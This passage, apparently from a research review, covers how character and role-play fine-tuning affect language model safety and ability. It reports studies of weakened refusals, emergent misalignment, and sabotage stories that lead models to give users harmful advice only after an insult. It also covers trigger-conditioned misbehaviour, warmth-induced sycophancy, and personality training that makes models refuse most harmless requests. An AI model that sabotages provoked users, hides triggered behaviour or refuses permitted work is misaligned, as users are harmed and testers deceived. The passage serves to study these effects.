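In Llama 3, remarks in the training data about being an AI did much to preserve refusals. But a clockmaker breaks character if she says she is a language model, and the persona prompt that Zhao and colleagues used for RoleBench characters forbids such admissions. Good character data may therefore lack the sentences that help a model keep refusing.

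The layout of the training answers also affects safety. Li and colleagues rewrote a medical dataset as structured lists without changing its meaning, and the share of unsafe answers from the Llama 3 model trained on it fell from 15.3% to 4.5%. Dialogue rarely looks like a structured list, so the layout of character data could also weaken refusals, regardless of which character is speaking.

#### The comparison that would separate them

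A direct test would start with one set of harmless questions and several sets of answers, matched for length and layout. A developer would train a copy of the same model on each set, using the same settings, and compare their refusal rates:

| Training answers | Compare with | A lower refusal rate would point to |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuning itself |
| Kind character | Ordinary assistant | Playing any character |
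| Villain | Kind character | The villain's values |

The test would also need to include the original model with only a persona prompt, because prompts can weaken refusals without any training. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that models with a persona were more likely than the default assistant to comply with harmful requests at the start of a conversation. They were also more likely to refuse harmless ones. As the conversation went on, they refused more of the harmful requests and moved back towards the default assistant's behaviour. This drift weakens the character but also restores some refusals of harmful requests, so training that prevents drift might prevent this recovery too.

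Zhao and colleagues tested how a persona prompt affects role-play scores, but they don't report its effect on refusals. They also don't include a copy of the model trained on ordinary assistant answers to RoleBench's questions. Refusals fell a lot after role-play fine-tuning in their experiment, but without these comparisons we can't tell how much of the drop came from the characters' values and how much from the training itself.

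A 2026 study of warmth shows how useful the missing copy can be. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, trained models on 15,870 ChatGPT conversations, either as originally written or with the assistant's replies rewritten to sound warm. The table shows how often the models responded safely to 700 harmful prompts:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Original replies | Warm replies |
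|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 84% | 79% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93% | 87% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 89% | 86% |

Qwen3-8B's score fell after training on warm replies, but it fell slightly further after training on the original replies (middle column), so warmth doesn't seem to explain the fall. Differences of two or three points could easily be noise with 700 prompts, so the study doesn't show a consistent effect of tone on safety. It also tested only a change in an assistant's tone, which is much milder than teaching a model to speak as a murderer.

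### Why harmless training can do this

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked a model's weights as this kind of damage happened. They trained one copy of a model on harmful answers and recorded the direction in which its weights moved. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly, an ordinary instruction dataset, and measured how far its weights moved in that direction.

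The weights moved steadily towards the harmful copy, although the Dolly data was benign. The model's safety score, as rated by a reward model, started at about 5 and was still about 4 after most of this movement, then dropped sharply to below 1. A developer who checks refusals only early in training could therefore miss the problem.

Forgetting may not be the full explanation. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning shifts the internal features that trigger refusals, rather than only making the model stop using them. However, that experiment trained Llama 3.1 8B on ten harmful examples, so it is weaker evidence about ordinary character data.

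### How SaRFT selects and restrains examples

Zhao and colleagues propose a remedy called Safety-Aware Role-Play Fine-Tuning (SaRFT). It identifies training examples that seem to push the model towards unsafe behaviour and limits how much the model can change when trained on them. It needs no extra safety data.

To find those examples, SaRFT calculates how likely the original model is to give each training reply under three conditions:

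- **Reference:** no system prompt.
- **Role:** a prompt with the character's profile.
- **Unsafe:** the same profile, plus an instruction to be unhelpful, disrespectful and dishonest and to ignore moral and legal limits.

Each example then gets two scores, which are log-likelihood ratios:

s_role = log p_role − log p_ref

s_unsafe = log p_unsafe − log p_ref

A high role score means that the profile makes the reply much more likely, and a high unsafe score means that the profile and the unsafe instruction together do so. SaRFT selects an example if its unsafe score is higher than its role score. Here are two invented examples:

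| Log-probability, reference | Role | Unsafe | s_role | s_unsafe | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | −36 | −35 | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| −40 | −34 | −36 | 6 | 4 | No |

Both scores subtract the same reference value, so SaRFT's selection depends only on whether adding the unsafe instruction makes the reply more likely. In the first row, the instruction makes the reply about 2.7 times as likely.

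The model still learns from every example through the usual SFT loss. On the selected ones, SaRFT adds a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original model's:

L = L_SFT + λ × L_KL

L_KL = Σ p_new × log(p_new / p_ref)

The penalty is zero if fine-tuning doesn't change the model's predictions. Suppose the original model starts a reply with an apology 80% of the time and with a blunt "No" 20% of the time. If fine-tuning changes this to an even split, the penalty at that point is 0.22. If it makes the blunt opening 90% likely, the penalty is 1.15. The constant λ sets the penalty's weight, and the team chose it separately for each character.

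### What SaRFT recovers

SaRFT recovered much of the loss in all three models. These are averages over the same ten characters:

| Model and training | Refusals, SFT | Refusals, SaRFT | Role-play score, SFT | Role-play score, SaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B, all weights | 72.97% | 87.08% | 26.62 | 26.91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, all weights | 81.31% | 91.98% | 26.44 | 26.33 |
| Gemma 2 9B, all weights | 91.44% | 95.15% | 28.58 | 28.69 |
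| LLaMA-3 8B, LoRA | 83.32% | 93.55% | 27.62 | 26.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA | 82.96% | 92.93% | 26.58 | 25.47 |
| Gemma 2 9B, LoRA | 85.69% | 96.98% | 29.44 | 28.01 |

With all weights trained, LLaMA regained about 14 of the 22 points it had lost, at almost the same role-play score. With LoRA, all three models came within about 1.5 points of their original refusal rates, but they lost 1.1 to 1.4 points of role-play score, or roughly 15 to 20% of their gain from ordinary fine-tuning.

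Other remedies had worse trade-offs on fully trained LLaMA. Adding examples of refusals to the training data raised the refusal rate only from 72.97% to 76.72%. ROSE, which steers the model away from unsafe words as it writes, restored the rate to 94.48% but lost more than half of the gain in role-play.

The team also applied the same penalty to randomly chosen examples to test whether the selection rule was necessary. This raised LLaMA's refusals from 72.97% to 82.86%, about 70% of SaRFT's improvement. Applying the penalty only to examples that SaRFT had rejected raised them to 82.26%. Using SaRFT's selection rule added another four or five points and avoided a loss of about one point in the role-play score.

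These results suggest that much of the damage comes from the model moving away from its original behaviour in general, since keeping it close to that behaviour on almost any examples helps. But the same restraint could also stop the model from learning a villain's values, so the results aren't conclusive.

*DataShield* (2026) lends some support to the selection rule. It found that some examples in ordinary datasets weaken safety far more than others, and that models trained on the 1,000 examples it rated least risky were safer than the original instruction-tuned models.

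However, the rule can flag a hostile character's reply as unsafe merely because it is rude, since the unsafe prompt asks for someone unhelpful and disrespectful. When Zhao and colleagues inspected Gaston's data, the selected replies tended to be more abrasive and exaggerated than the others. SaRFT selected about 41% of his examples and then kept the model closer to the original assistant on them. Marta's "No. Tuesday." could be treated the same way, because it is unhelpful, though harmless. A small softening of the villains could go unnoticed in the role-play score, which measures overlap in wording and averages villains together with kind characters.

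A developer can also try to restore a model's refusals after fine-tuning. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes copying the internal direction associated with refusals from the original model into the fine-tuned model's weights. The method is meant to leave answers to harmless requests intact. A good test for role-play models would be whether a character who insults her customers still does so after the repair, while refusing to help build a bomb.

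### Evidence from newer models

Zhao and colleagues trained only models from 2024 with at most 9 billion parameters. As of December 2026, there appears to be no direct replication with a larger or newer model. The Qwen3-8B results show that benign fine-tuning can still weaken refusals in a more recent model, but that model is no larger than the ones in the original experiment.

A developer may be able to protect refusals by writing them into the role. For example, Marta could decline a dangerous request as curtly as she declines to hurry a repair. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* describes training dialogues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, speaking in character, answered adversarial attacks from some of the simulated users. These dialogues could help preserve refusals, but that would depend on how often Claude refused the attacks. A fair test would compare models trained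 with and without them.

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* that a model can refuse nearly all plain harmful requests under ordinary conditions and still comply when something in the prompt activates a malicious character it has learned. Future replications will therefore need to test more than plain harmful requests.

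## Do trained character traits spread into the assistant's wider behaviour?

A model trained to play a cruel character might still be somewhat cruel when nobody has asked it to play one. Much of this change would not show up in refusal rates, because a model could still refuse to explain how to build a bomb while giving harmful medical advice or agreeing with whatever a user believes.

### Emergent misalignment

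In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues first described it in 2025, in models trained to write insecure code. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, produced the same effect in four open models. The models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 17–35% of the time after training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good advice from the same fields.

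One explanation is that a model uses the same internal representation of a malicious character for every subject. Training that strengthens that representation in answers about medicine would then affect answers about politics too.

Su and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B on answers from an evil character or answers containing incorrect advice. The evil-character data produced far more malice on other subjects and hardly changed the models' general knowledge. The incorrect advice lowered general knowledge but produced almost no malice. The judge counted an answer as malicious only if it showed clear intent to harm or control people, or supported illegal or unethical acts, which may be why bad advice seemed less dangerous here than in the work by Vetter and colleagues.

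Vetter and colleagues examined their models with sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's activations into features that tend to respond to recognisable kinds of text. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features linked to jailbreak personas, manipulation, sarcasm and role-play, and weakened those linked to refusals and the assistant's identity. Artificially strengthening one "harmful persona" feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Suppressing a different feature in misaligned versions of Gemma 2 9B cut the rate of misaligned answers to about 1%.

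The sarcasm and role-play features on that list became stronger in models trained on harmful advice. This is worrying for anyone training a character like Marta the clockmaker, but it doesn't show that training a model to be sarcastic makes it harmful.

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that some harmful models described themselves as misaligned while others identified as aligned AI systems, so a single evil character may be too simple an explanation for their behaviour. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning can also make the characters a model plays less distinct, which would damage role-play as well as safety.

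### Traits learned from stories

In emergent misalignment, the training examples usually show the assistant itself behaving badly. *Story Imprinting* (September 2026) tested whether an assistant would also pick up traits from human characters in fiction.

The researchers had language models write dialogues in which one person helped another, then add narration to turn them into short stories. In most of the training examples, a user asked for a story and the assistant wrote it. The researchers then tested the trained models in ordinary chats unrelated to stories.

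One experiment trained an assistant on stories in which a helper gave good advice until the other person insulted them. The helper then stayed calm and friendly but began to give subtly harmful advice. The stories covered everyday matters such as planning a trip, while the test conversations included medicine, finance and home safety. In one test, the assistant gave careful advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, then recommended bypassing it after the user was rude.

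In a second experiment, the trait appeared only in the narration. The helper gave competent advice about spreadsheets, but their body language suggested they liked or disliked the work. The trained model was then asked to choose between a spreadsheet task and one that involved comforting somebody.

| Trait in the stories | Model | Behaviour measured | Trained on stories without the trait | Trained on stories with it |
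|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage after an insult, 100 of 6,000 stories | GPT-4.1 | Harmful advice to rude users | 0.9% | 16% |
| Sabotage after an insult, 100 of 6,000 stories | Kimi-K2.6 | Harmful advice to rude users | 5.0% | 18.6% |
| Sabotage after an insult, 2,000 of 6,000 stories | Kimi-K2.6 | Harmful advice to rude users | 5.0% | 59.9% |
| Likes spreadsheets | Kimi-K2.6 | Chooses the spreadsheet task | 43% | 66% |
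| Dislikes spreadsheets | Kimi-K2.6 | Chooses the spreadsheet task | 43% | 16% |

The GPT-4.1 model trained on 100 sabotage stories never gave harmful advice to polite users, so a developer who tested it only with polite prompts would have found nothing wrong. The spreadsheet preference also spread to related tasks. Models whose characters liked spreadsheets chose logic puzzles over recommending comforting books and films 61% of the time, compared with 32% for models whose characters disliked them.

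The result for 100 sabotage stories is less conclusive than it looks, because an assistant that withdraws safe advice after an insult may only be trying to placate the user. The researchers therefore ran a second test with fixed messages, in which the insult had nothing to do with the earlier advice. For example, one user asked whether to stir banana or honey, which can give infants botulism, into their eight-month-old son's oatmeal.

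In this test, GPT-4.1 trained on 100 sabotage stories almost never recommended the unsafe option. With 2,000 sabotage stories, it recommended that option after an insult 8–64% of the time, depending on the question. Kimi gave unsafe recommendations 3–22% of the time after 100 stories, but a version trained only on harmless stories also gave them 12.6% of the time on one question. The evidence is therefore strong that a trait can transfer, but mixed on whether 100 stories are enough.

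### Which characters influence the assistant

*Story Imprinting* also compared characters by giving each type a harmless quirk. Half of the 8,000 stories featured a polite and helpful character, and the other half featured a different type. In half of the stories in each group, someone told the character not to do something. The helpful character then began talking about bees, and the other type talked about crows. The researchers repeated the training with the animals swapped, in case one was easier to learn.

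The assistant picked up the helpful character's quirk about 50% of the time and a dismissive character's quirk about 10% of the time. Sarcastic characters and secret saboteurs also had less influence than helpful ones. The gap was smallest when the other character was polite but asked for help instead of giving it, with rates of about 30% for the helpful character and 20% for the other. Whether a character was human seemed to matter little, since quirks from stories about AIs didn't transfer significantly better than those from stories about humans in preliminary tests.

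When the stories differed only in the name of the helper's university, GPT-4.1 unexpectedly picked up the helper's quirk more often if the university was elite (49.6% of the time, compared with 21.7% for other universities).

When the system prompt specified a dismissive persona, the main result reversed and the dismissive character's quirk became the more common one. The model had learned both quirks, and its current persona influenced which one appeared.

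This is fairly good news for a developer training Marta. Her habits should appear mainly when a prompt asks for someone like her, although a 10% leak would still matter in a product with many users. A courteous, knowledgeable adviser who turns treacherous when provoked may be riskier to train on than an openly rude shopkeeper.

The result also weakens the argument, based on the persona selection model, that labelling a performance as fiction keeps it separate from the assistant. The assistant picked up the characters' traits even though the user had asked for a story about other people.

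Unlike in role-play fine-tuning, the model in these experiments narrated its characters instead of speaking as them, and the stories were synthetic and repeated the same trait many times. Some simple triggered habits survived when the researchers mixed in ordinary chat data, but in a base model, mixing in pretraining-like text made transfer from the characters much weaker.

### Character training before harmful training

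If a bad character can spread, a well-established one might be hard to displace. *Context Awareness*, a project from early 2026, tested this using the personas from *Open Character Training*. The team fine-tuned each model on harmful advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, then asked it eight general questions. An LLM judge scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values, and scores of 30 or below counted as critically misaligned.

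Without character training, 7.0% of the answers from Qwen 2.5 7B were critically misaligned. Every persona lowered that rate, to between 4.4% for the humorous persona and 6.0% for the misaligned one. On Llama 3.1 8B, most personas gave strong protection against such answers. The loving and flourishing personas produced none in 1,200 attempts each, but the sarcastic persona produced them 17.2% of the time, compared with 5.3% on Qwen.

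The team suggests that training on sarcasm taught Llama to state the opposite of the intended meaning. The judge may also have scored some sarcastic answers as sincere bad advice. Either way, the same character training can protect one model and make another worse.

The Qwen result is also uncertain. All the personas are compared with the same model, so an unusually bad result for that model would make every persona look protective. With 1,200 answers per persona, the difference between 7.0% and 6.0% could easily be chance. The average alignment scores, which rise from 80.0 without character training to about 85 with it, are somewhat better evidence of a protective effect.

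The team's preferred explanation is that character training teaches a model to distinguish between kinds of messages, so it treats a harmful example as information about a task and not about itself. But a model trained on a constitution devoted to this skill had a critical rate of 7.9%, slightly worse than with no character training. A simpler possibility is that any substantial extra training makes a model harder to change. The team could have tested this by giving another copy the same amount of ordinary assistant training.

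### Training on personality statements

Latent Personality Alignment tries to make a model safer by training it on statements from personality questionnaires. In the first version (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026), the model learned to agree with 45 statements of desirable traits and disagree with 21 statements of undesirable ones. None of the statements described a harmful request.

The method uses latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations while it learns:

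min over θ of max over δ of L(f(x) + δ, y), with the size of δ limited to ε

Here x is the statement, f(x) is the model's internal representation of it, and y is the correct reply. Training first searches for the disturbance δ that most increases the loss L, such as one that pushes the model to agree with "I insult people". It then adjusts the weights θ so that the model disagrees anyway. The hope is that this makes jailbreaks less effective, since they also push the model towards bad behaviour.

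In Llama 3 8B, the success rate of direct harmful requests fell from 17% to 5%, and that of one automated jailbreak fell from 26% to 6%. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) later trained Qwen3-8B only to disagree with undesirable statements, which brought success rates close to zero for direct requests and five kinds of jailbreak.

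Some of that resistance is excessive caution. The first version refused 97.3% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. The later version refused 66%, still more than the 53% the model refused before training.

It is also unclear how much the personality traits matter. Le and colleagues found that reversing the correct answers made Llama more vulnerable than the original model to most attacks. But Merzouk and colleagues found that reversed, shuffled or irrelevant statements could also make Qwen resistant, though this damaged its general knowledge much more. Their main method trains the model to always reply "I do not agree with this statement", so it may be teaching a general habit of disagreeing, which is close to refusing. They suggest testing this by comparing the model's internal directions for disagreement and refusal.

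Neither version tested role-play. A model trained to reject statements such as "I insult people" might also play a rude character less convincingly.

### Warmth and the data that changed its effect

Training a model to sound warmer can also make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five models on assistant replies rewritten to sound warmer without changing their content. The models' error rates on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The models refused harmful requests about as often as before.

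Two of the models also learned from a cold version of the same replies. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the original models'. A cold manner therefore doesn't seem to increase errors in the same way, which is encouraging for Marta.

Cheung and Yang did find that warmth could weaken refusals, but not consistently. They rewrote one set of conversations in several ways and measured how often the trained models answered harmful instructions without a standard refusal phrase:

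| Training data | SmolLM3-3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 95.7% | 40.3% | 60.7% |
| Warm replies | 51.7% | 56.3% | 49.0% | 36.0% |
| Blunt users, original replies | 18.0% | 22.3% | 35.7% | 32.3% |
| Blunt users, warm and calming replies | 42.3% | 27.7% | 41.3% | 26.7% |

Warm replies made two models less safe and two safer. The proposed remedy, in the last row, left all four safer than ordinary warmth did, although only Llama's improvement passed the study's corrected significance test. Cheung and Yang say the remedy also made all four models safer than the originals, but in their figures SmolLM3 and Qwen answered slightly more of the harmful instructions after this training than before it.

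The proposed explanation is that a model trained on ordinary warm conversations learns both to be kind and to go along with the user. Conversations with blunt, sceptical users can separate these habits, because the assistant in them stays kind without giving in. However, the instructions for rewriting the replies also included refusing harmful requests when needed, so the model may have learned some refusals directly from the data.

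The same idea could help with character data. If Marta is both rude and careless about safety in every scene, a model may learn to associate the two traits. A developer could include scenes where she rudely stops a customer from doing something dangerous.

### The trait, the label and the form of the data

These studies seem to conflict largely because they trained different traits. Malice and sabotage spread in harmful ways, while caring personas gave some protection against later harmful training. Warmth made models more likely to agree with false beliefs, and coldness mostly didn't. Marta's curtness is much closer to coldness than to malice, but Llama's bad result with sarcasm shows that a developer would still need to test each model.

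Labelling the character also helps limit the spread of its traits. According to *Context Awareness*, Betley and colleagues trained one model to write insecure code only when a particular marker appeared. The model gave misaligned answers about half the time with the marker and less than 0.1% of the time without it. In a related technique called inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction such as "You are a misaligned AI" during harmful training and remove it afterwards. This greatly reduces the spread.

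A persona prompt may similarly keep a villain's behaviour from spreading, but it can also trigger that behaviour, as a set phrase did for the malicious characters that Su and colleagues trained. *Story Imprinting* shows that a character's behaviour can spread to the assistant despite a label when the character resembles the assistant.

The form of the data may also matter. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that strongly activated the harmful features and found many stories about villains and domination. Training on these human-written documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on model-written questions and answers based on the same content clearly changed the models' behaviour.

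Either the question-and-answer format or the model's phrasing could explain the difference. But the format can't be the whole explanation for character traits in general, because *Story Imprinting* also found transfer in a base model trained on plain stories. Those stories were written by a model and repeated the same few traits, while the web documents were much more varied.

Role-play datasets differ in who wrote the lines and how they are formatted. CoSER puts novelists' lines into a chat format, while RoleLLM's answers are model-written and in question-and-answer form, which looks like the riskier combination. Researchers could test this directly by training models to play the same villain on human-written or model-written lines, in chat or story format, with or without a persona prompt. They would then remove the prompt and ask each model for ordinary advice, sometimes politely and sometimes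 after an insult.

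## Does staying in character cost accuracy and usefulness?

Playing a harmless character could still make a model less helpful. Whether it does depends on what "helpful" means, which could be ability (whether the model gets facts right and can reason from them), compliance (whether it does what the user asks), or pleasantness (whether its tone is friendly).

When Marta the clockmaker says "No. Tuesday.", she is accurate but curtly turns down the request. A harsh book reviewer might instead read a manuscript carefully and deliver the review on time, but hurt the author's feelings. A developer who trains a critical character gives up pleasantness on purpose, so a lower pleasantness score isn't a problem, though a loss of ability usually is. Compliance is harder to judge, because a stubborn character like Marta should refuse some requests, but in a game she still has to look up the shop's stock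 correctly.

### Knowledge and reasoning after character training

*Open Character Training* provides the most direct test of ability. It ran five standard benchmarks on its three models before and after training them on the flourishing, loving and misaligned personas. TruthfulQA tests whether a model picks true statements over popular misconceptions. ARC Challenge covers school science, and MMLU covers many academic subjects. Winogrande and HellaSwag test common-sense understanding of everyday sentences. The table shows the change in each score, in percentage points.

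| Model and persona | TruthfulQA | Winogrande | HellaSwag | ARC | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, flourishing | −3.0 | −1.1 | −1.6 | −3.2 | −3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, loving | −0.5 | −1.0 | −2.2 | −0.8 | −2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, misaligned | −11.8 | −3.8 | −4.1 | −17.3 | −13.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, flourishing | −6.8 | +10.7 | +1.2 | +2.3 | +0.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, loving | −7.3 | +10.5 | +0.1 | +1.5 | +0.3 |
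| Qwen 2.5 7B, misaligned | −19.1 | +7.7 | −1.0 | −6.3 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B, flourishing | +0.6 | +1.5 | +6.0 | −1.7 | −1.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B, loving | +2.7 | +3.4 | +5.3 | −1.8 | −1.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B, misaligned | −8.1 | +0.6 | +3.7 | −9.7 | −3.8 |

The team concludes that character training doesn't degrade ability and that only the misaligned persona caused notable losses. Most of the table supports this. Llama's MMLU score fell from 67.4% to 64.1% with the flourishing persona and to 65.3% with the loving one, but each of those scores has a standard error of more than three points.

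Qwen's TruthfulQA score is an exception. It fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing persona and 47.4% with the loving one, both of which are benign. The standard error is only 1.2 points, so the drops are probably not due to chance. Their cause is unclear. The loving persona may be more willing to go along with popular beliefs, but that doesn't readily explain the similar drop for the flourishing persona, which is supposed to tell hard truths.

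Qwen's Winogrande score changed even more, rising 8 to 11 points with all three personas. Training a model to be malicious is unlikely to improve its common sense, so the test's format may have kept the original Qwen's score below its real ability. If so, other changes of a few points could also have little to do with ability.

The misaligned persona's loss of accuracy is partly intended, since many of its training examples were subtly wrong answers to ordinary questions. Llama's ARC score fell from 59.2% to 41.9%. Qwen lost 19 points on TruthfulQA but less than one on MMLU, which suggests that training made it less likely to choose true answers without removing much of its knowledge.

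Training a model to make a character's decisions also seems to reduce its abilities only slightly. Lai and colleagues trained models to take a role's side in ethical dilemmas and found only small changes in scores on mathematics, general knowledge and TruthfulQA, though Llama 3 8B's score dropped moderately on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. But in *PersonaEval*, Zhou and colleagues found that two character-tuned versions of ByteDance's Doubao were worse than the originals at identifying who was speaking in a dialogue. They suggest that memorising patterns about roles may have interfered with reasoning.

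None of these results covers the personas most like Marta. The *Open Character Training* benchmarks left out the sarcastic, nonchalant and impulsive personas. The impulsive one might lose accuracy because it jumps to conclusions.

### Accuracy in conversation

The benchmarks in *Open Character Training* compare the probabilities a model gives to each possible answer in a list. The model never writes a reply, so its character has little chance to affect the result.

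A model can keep its benchmark scores and still give worse answers in conversation. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), the journal version of their earlier work on warmth, reports that warm models made more factual errors even though their MMLU and mathematics scores mostly held up. The exception was Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. When the user expressed sadness, the gap in errors between the warm models and the originals widened from 7.4 to 11.9 points. Warm replies were also shorter, but controlling for length only reduced the average gap to 7.0 points.

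The journal version adds GPT-4o to the two models already trained on cold replies, and GPT-4o's error rate after this training stayed close to its original rate. Making these models less pleasant therefore reduced their accuracy little or not at all, though the cold replies were direct and neutral and didn't insult or obstruct anyone.

Prompting a model to be warm can also make it less accurate. In the 2025 preprint, Ibrahim and colleagues gave a system prompt asking for warmth to two models that hadn't been fine-tuned for it. When users stated a false belief, error rates rose by up to 14 percentage points for Qwen 32B and 12 for Llama 70B. The effect was generally weaker and less consistent than with fine-tuning.

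### How training for correct answers can weaken a character

Conversely, training for ability can make characters less distinct. *PerMix-RLVR* studies this in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which developers use to improve models' mathematics and programming. A program gives the model a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A penalty, scaled by a constant β, discourages the model from moving too far from its original behaviour.

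With a reward V and a penalty of this kind, the best possible model gives each reply a probability proportional to

p_original × e^(V/β)

Every correct reply is therefore multiplied by e^(1/β), every wrong one by 1, and the results are scaled so that they add up to 1. The program ignores style, but a voice that reaches the right answer more often has more of its replies multiplied. If a voice is right with probability μ, its new share of the replies is proportional to

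old share × [1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) × μ]

Suppose a model answers arithmetic questions half the time in a patient voice that writes out its steps and half the time in Marta's curt one. The patient voice is right 60% of the time and the curt one 40%. With β at 1, the factors in brackets are 2.03 and 1.69, so the patient voice ends up with about 55% of the replies and the curt one with about 45%. The last column replaces Marta with a character who never gets the answer right.

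| β | Multiplier for a correct reply | Voices right 60% and 40% of the time | Voices right 60% and 0% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 55% and 45% | 67% and 33% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 58% and 42% | 83% and 17% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 60% and 40% | nearly 100% and 0% |

As β falls, the split between the first two voices approaches a limit of 60% and 40%. By this argument, RLVR makes a somewhat less accurate voice less common, but nearly eliminates a voice only if it is very inaccurate. Marta's voice would remain, but the voice of a character who can't do arithmetic might disappear.

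The argument depends on treating style and reasoning as separable, a simplification the study acknowledges. For example, Marta's short replies are part of her style, but they also leave her less room to work out an answer.

An LLM judge compared solutions to mathematics problems that two existing models wrote in the persona of a kindergartner. It rated Llama 3.1 8B's solution more childlike than that of the RLVR-trained Qwen3-32B in 50% of pairs and less childlike in 33%. The two models also differ in size, maker and training data, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of RLVR itself.

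In a controlled experiment, researchers trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same school mathematics problems. The proposed remedy, PerMix-RLVR, adds a randomly chosen persona prompt to each problem and otherwise leaves reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) unchanged. They then tested the models on harder problems with 16 new personas. They measured stability as the accuracy with the worst persona divided by the accuracy with the best, and consistency as PersonaGym's five-point score for staying in character.

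| Training | Worst persona | Best persona | Stability | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 46.0% | 0.62 | 3.19 |
| SFT on worked solutions | 30.3% | 37.2% | 0.81 | 2.53 |
| RLVR | 34.0% | 49.6% | 0.68 | 3.06 |
| PerMix-RLVR | 41.0% | 48.6% | 0.82 | 3.41 |

PerMix-RLVR averaged 47.1% accuracy across the personas, about the same as ordinary RLVR's 46.8%, and had higher persona consistency. It also raised the worst persona's accuracy by 7 points over RLVR, which is convincing evidence that it improves stability.

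The evidence about character is weaker. The consistency scores all fit averages of 32 whole-number ratings, as two judges would produce for 16 personas. If so, the drop from 3.19 to 3.06 under RLVR is a total of four points across 32 ratings. The idea that RLVR filters styles has better support from PersonaGym's score for a persona's way of speaking, which fell further, from 2.44 to 2.13, and returned to 2.44 with PerMix-RLVR.

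Two results don't fit the theory well. SFT on ordinary worked solutions damaged consistency much more than RLVR did, so imitating plain text may harm a character more than rewarding correct answers does. PerMix-RLVR also scored above the untrained model, although its reward never depended on staying in character. The formula explains why adding personas might limit the damage, but not why it would raise the score.

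High stability in accuracy across personas isn't always desirable in role-play. The test personas included a kindergartner and someone described as dumb. A tutoring company would want correct answers whatever the persona, but a novelist would want a five-year-old character to get competition problems wrong.

### Following instructions in a role

Compliance needs its own tests, because a model can give the right answer without following the user's instructions on how to give it. *RoleMRC* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write about 38,000 training examples for 10,200 invented characters. Some examples nest one instruction inside another, such as telling a character to answer in fewer than five words. Others contain a conflict, such as a system prompt that allows only questions about gardening and a user who asks about something else. In that case, the model complies by refusing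 to answer.

The team trained base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on this data mixed with other role-play and general instructions, using SFT and then DPO. The table compares the resulting Llama model with Meta's own instruction-tuned version and with Humanish, a role-play model that another developer fine-tuned from Meta's version. An LLM judge scored the first three rows, and the last two are general benchmarks that assign no role.

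| Test | Meta's version | Humanish | RoleMRC, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks in the character's style | 84.5% | 49.8% | 97.0% |
| Follows nested instructions | 44.3% | 19.6% | 79.1% |
| Puts the system prompt first | 9.5% | 4.8% | 83.3% |
| General instructions (IFEval) | 57.7% | 55.2% | 46.6% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.4% | 71.7% | 58.5% |

Training on instructions given to characters clearly made the model better at following them. The test used the same kinds of instruction as the training data, which favors the RoleMRC model. The percentages for prioritizing the system prompt are also consistent with a test of only 42 prompts. But gains this large are unlikely to be noise.

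The team also concludes that its models kept their general abilities, but this is true only in comparison with the base models, which had never been trained as assistants. On IFEval, the RoleMRC model beat base Llama's 16.7% but scored 11 points below Meta's assistant version. The gap shows that a mixture of this size is a poor substitute for Meta's assistant training. It doesn't show that role-play training destroyed anything, since the model never had Meta's training.

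Humanish is better evidence of what a model can lose in role-play training, because it started from Meta's finished assistant. It lost about 6 points in mathematics and 2.5 on general instructions. Its score for nested instructions within a role fell by more than half, so a developer who tested it only outside its roles would have missed most of the loss.

### Using tools

A character in a game may need to call other software, for example to check whether a spring is in stock. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* gives the clearest example of role-play training damaging this ability. The team fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3-8B, because LoRA had taught the model its characters' style but very little about their fictional world. It then measured tool use on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard:

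| Test | Original Qwen3-8B | After role-play SFT | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simple call | 75.8 | 71.9 | 75.2 |
| Several calls at once | 93.0 | 0.5 | 93.0 |
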